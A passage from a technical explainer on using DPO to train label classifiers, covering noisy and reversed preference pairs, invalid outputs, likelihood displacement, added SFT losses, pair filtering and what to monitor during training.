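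In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) also allow for reversed pairs and ties. Their method uses the current margin to classify each recorded preference as probably right, probably reversed or too weak to matter. It then reinforces the preference, reverses it or discourages a large margin. They swapped the answers in some pairs and compared the resulting models with an ordinary DPO model trained on the unswapped pairs. The table shows win rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 50% means equal quality.

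| Method | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |

ROPO is an earlier method that combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering. PLC-DPO did best at every noise level, but the test has only 80 prompts, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary DPO model trained on the swapped pairs, so it doesn't show how much the swaps harmed DPO.

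Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, while RE-PO averaged 49.2%. The RE-PO result conflicts with the gains reported in RE-PO's own paper. Cho, Ahn and Yun used one fixed recipe for each method, which may have suited RE-PO badly because it is sensitive to its settings.

A tie, where two answers are equally good, resembles a text on which annotators are evenly split. When 30% of the training pairs were ties, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time, while RE-PO beat it 51.6% of the time. If several annotators labelled each text, SFT is a simpler option because it can learn from the share of votes for each label.

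These experiments give no evidence about how either method performs on classification. Both methods judge a pair by its margin, which is zero for every pair when DPO starts. At that point, the margin can't distinguish a doubtful label from any other, even if the reference model gives that label a probability of 0.01. A developer training a classifier could instead have a person check the labels to which an SFT model gives very low probability on texts held out from its training.

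### Outputs outside the label list

DPO without prior SFT can produce a model that doesn't reliably give labels. Suppose that, before training, a model gives an urgent message a probability of 0.02 for "urgent", 0.01 for "nonurgent" and 0.97 for other text. If DPO raises the score of "urgent" by 2.5, lowers that of "nonurgent" by 2.5 and changes nothing else, the probability of "urgent" rises only to 0.20. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls to 0.47, but the model still writes something other than a label about 80% of the time.

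In the hateful-word experiment by Loftus and colleagues, DPO nearly doubled the preference-tuned model's invalid answers, while the general SFT model still gave none after DPO. The risk of invalid answers therefore depends on how well the starting model follows instructions.

A model that already follows instructions can do well without SFT on the task. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models to say which of two answers is better and explain why. An instruction-tuned model scored 87.0 on a standard benchmark before this training and 91.8 after DPO alone. A base model scored 87.7 after SFT and 92.7 after both SFT and DPO. The study doesn't report invalid outputs, but a model that often failed to give a verdict could hardly have scored 91.8.

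If the software restricts output to the permitted labels, a developer can still detect probability shifting to other text by adding up the labels' probabilities before the restriction.

### Adding an SFT loss

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add the SFT loss for the chosen answer:

combined loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss

where α is a weight that the developer sets. In the three-label example, the DPO loss falls by 0.11 and the SFT loss rises by 0.41. Any α above about 0.27 therefore makes the combined loss higher at the end than at the start.

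Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that the result is sensitive to α. They plotted the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the combined loss had the same weakness as DPO. It behaved well with α at 1, but at 10 it pulled the model far from the reference.

Even when its weight α looks small, the SFT loss can supply most of the initial upward push on the chosen answer's log-probability. With β at 0.1, DPO's initial push has a strength of 0.05. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2, so about four fifths of the total initial push came from SFT. They didn't test DPO without the SFT loss, so how much that loss contributed to their results is unknown.

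Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two replies per prompt and marked refusals as preferred over harmful replies. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so DPO often had to penalise one of the refusals. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding an SFT loss prevented the drop.

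Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the three-label example, the penalty outweighs the improvement in the DPO margin if its weight is above about 5.7. But Cho, Oh and colleagues point out that the loss can still fall if the rejected answer's probability gets close enough to zero.

Their own remedy replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. With equal weights, the average for "hate" can't fall below 0.15, however unlikely the trained model makes the label. The loss in the three-label example then falls only to 0.682 instead of 0.585. It reaches its minimum only when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1.

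Weakening the penalty on rejected answers could also make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effect of making chosen answers more likely from that of making rejected answers less likely. Early in training, making rejected answers less likely moved the model away from the desired behaviour outside the training distribution, but the results suggest that this penalty may still contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT in generalisation.

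### Choosing and filtering the pairs

Rejecting both wrong labels fixes the problem in the three-label example. If the developer adds a pair with "offensive" as the chosen label and "normal" as the rejected one, the combined first step moves the features in the direction (1.3, −2) instead of (−1, −2). The model then represents the post as more hostile but less targeted, so the score of "offensive" rises and the other two fall. The *SMARTER* experiments on hate speech rejected every wrong label, but they did not include a comparison that isolates the effect on displacement.

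Filtering out pairs whose two answers are too similar helps. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, as measured by the model's own features. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than DPO with an added SFT loss did on the full dataset. The number of words that differ between the answers, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement in chat data.

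However, their similarity score can't filter bare one-token labels. It compares the features from which the model predicts each token of the two answers. Two such labels follow the same prompt, so their features are identical and every pair scores zero. A developer could instead compare the labels' weights, only once for each pair.

The score is more useful for answers with rationales, but removing pairs whose answers both end in the same label is a simpler check and should come first. Such pairs can arise when a model asked to argue for a wrong label gives the correct one instead.

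A more recent paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, attributes displacement to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and changes the optimiser's steps to address it.

### What to monitor during training

The margin alone isn't enough to detect displacement, because it grows whether the chosen label becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely. Recording the chosen label's probability as well makes displacement visible. The public training record from Savage and colleagues' urinary infection task shows no displacement, since the chosen answer became more likely as the margin grew.

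Average probabilities can still look good when the model gets a group of texts badly wrong. A developer should also track accuracy over the full label list on held-out texts, and count the training texts for which the model still gives a wrong label a higher probability than the correct one. If the chosen label's probability starts to fall, stopping early is an easy first response. If the same texts stay wrong throughout training, a person should check their labels before the developer trains the model for longer.
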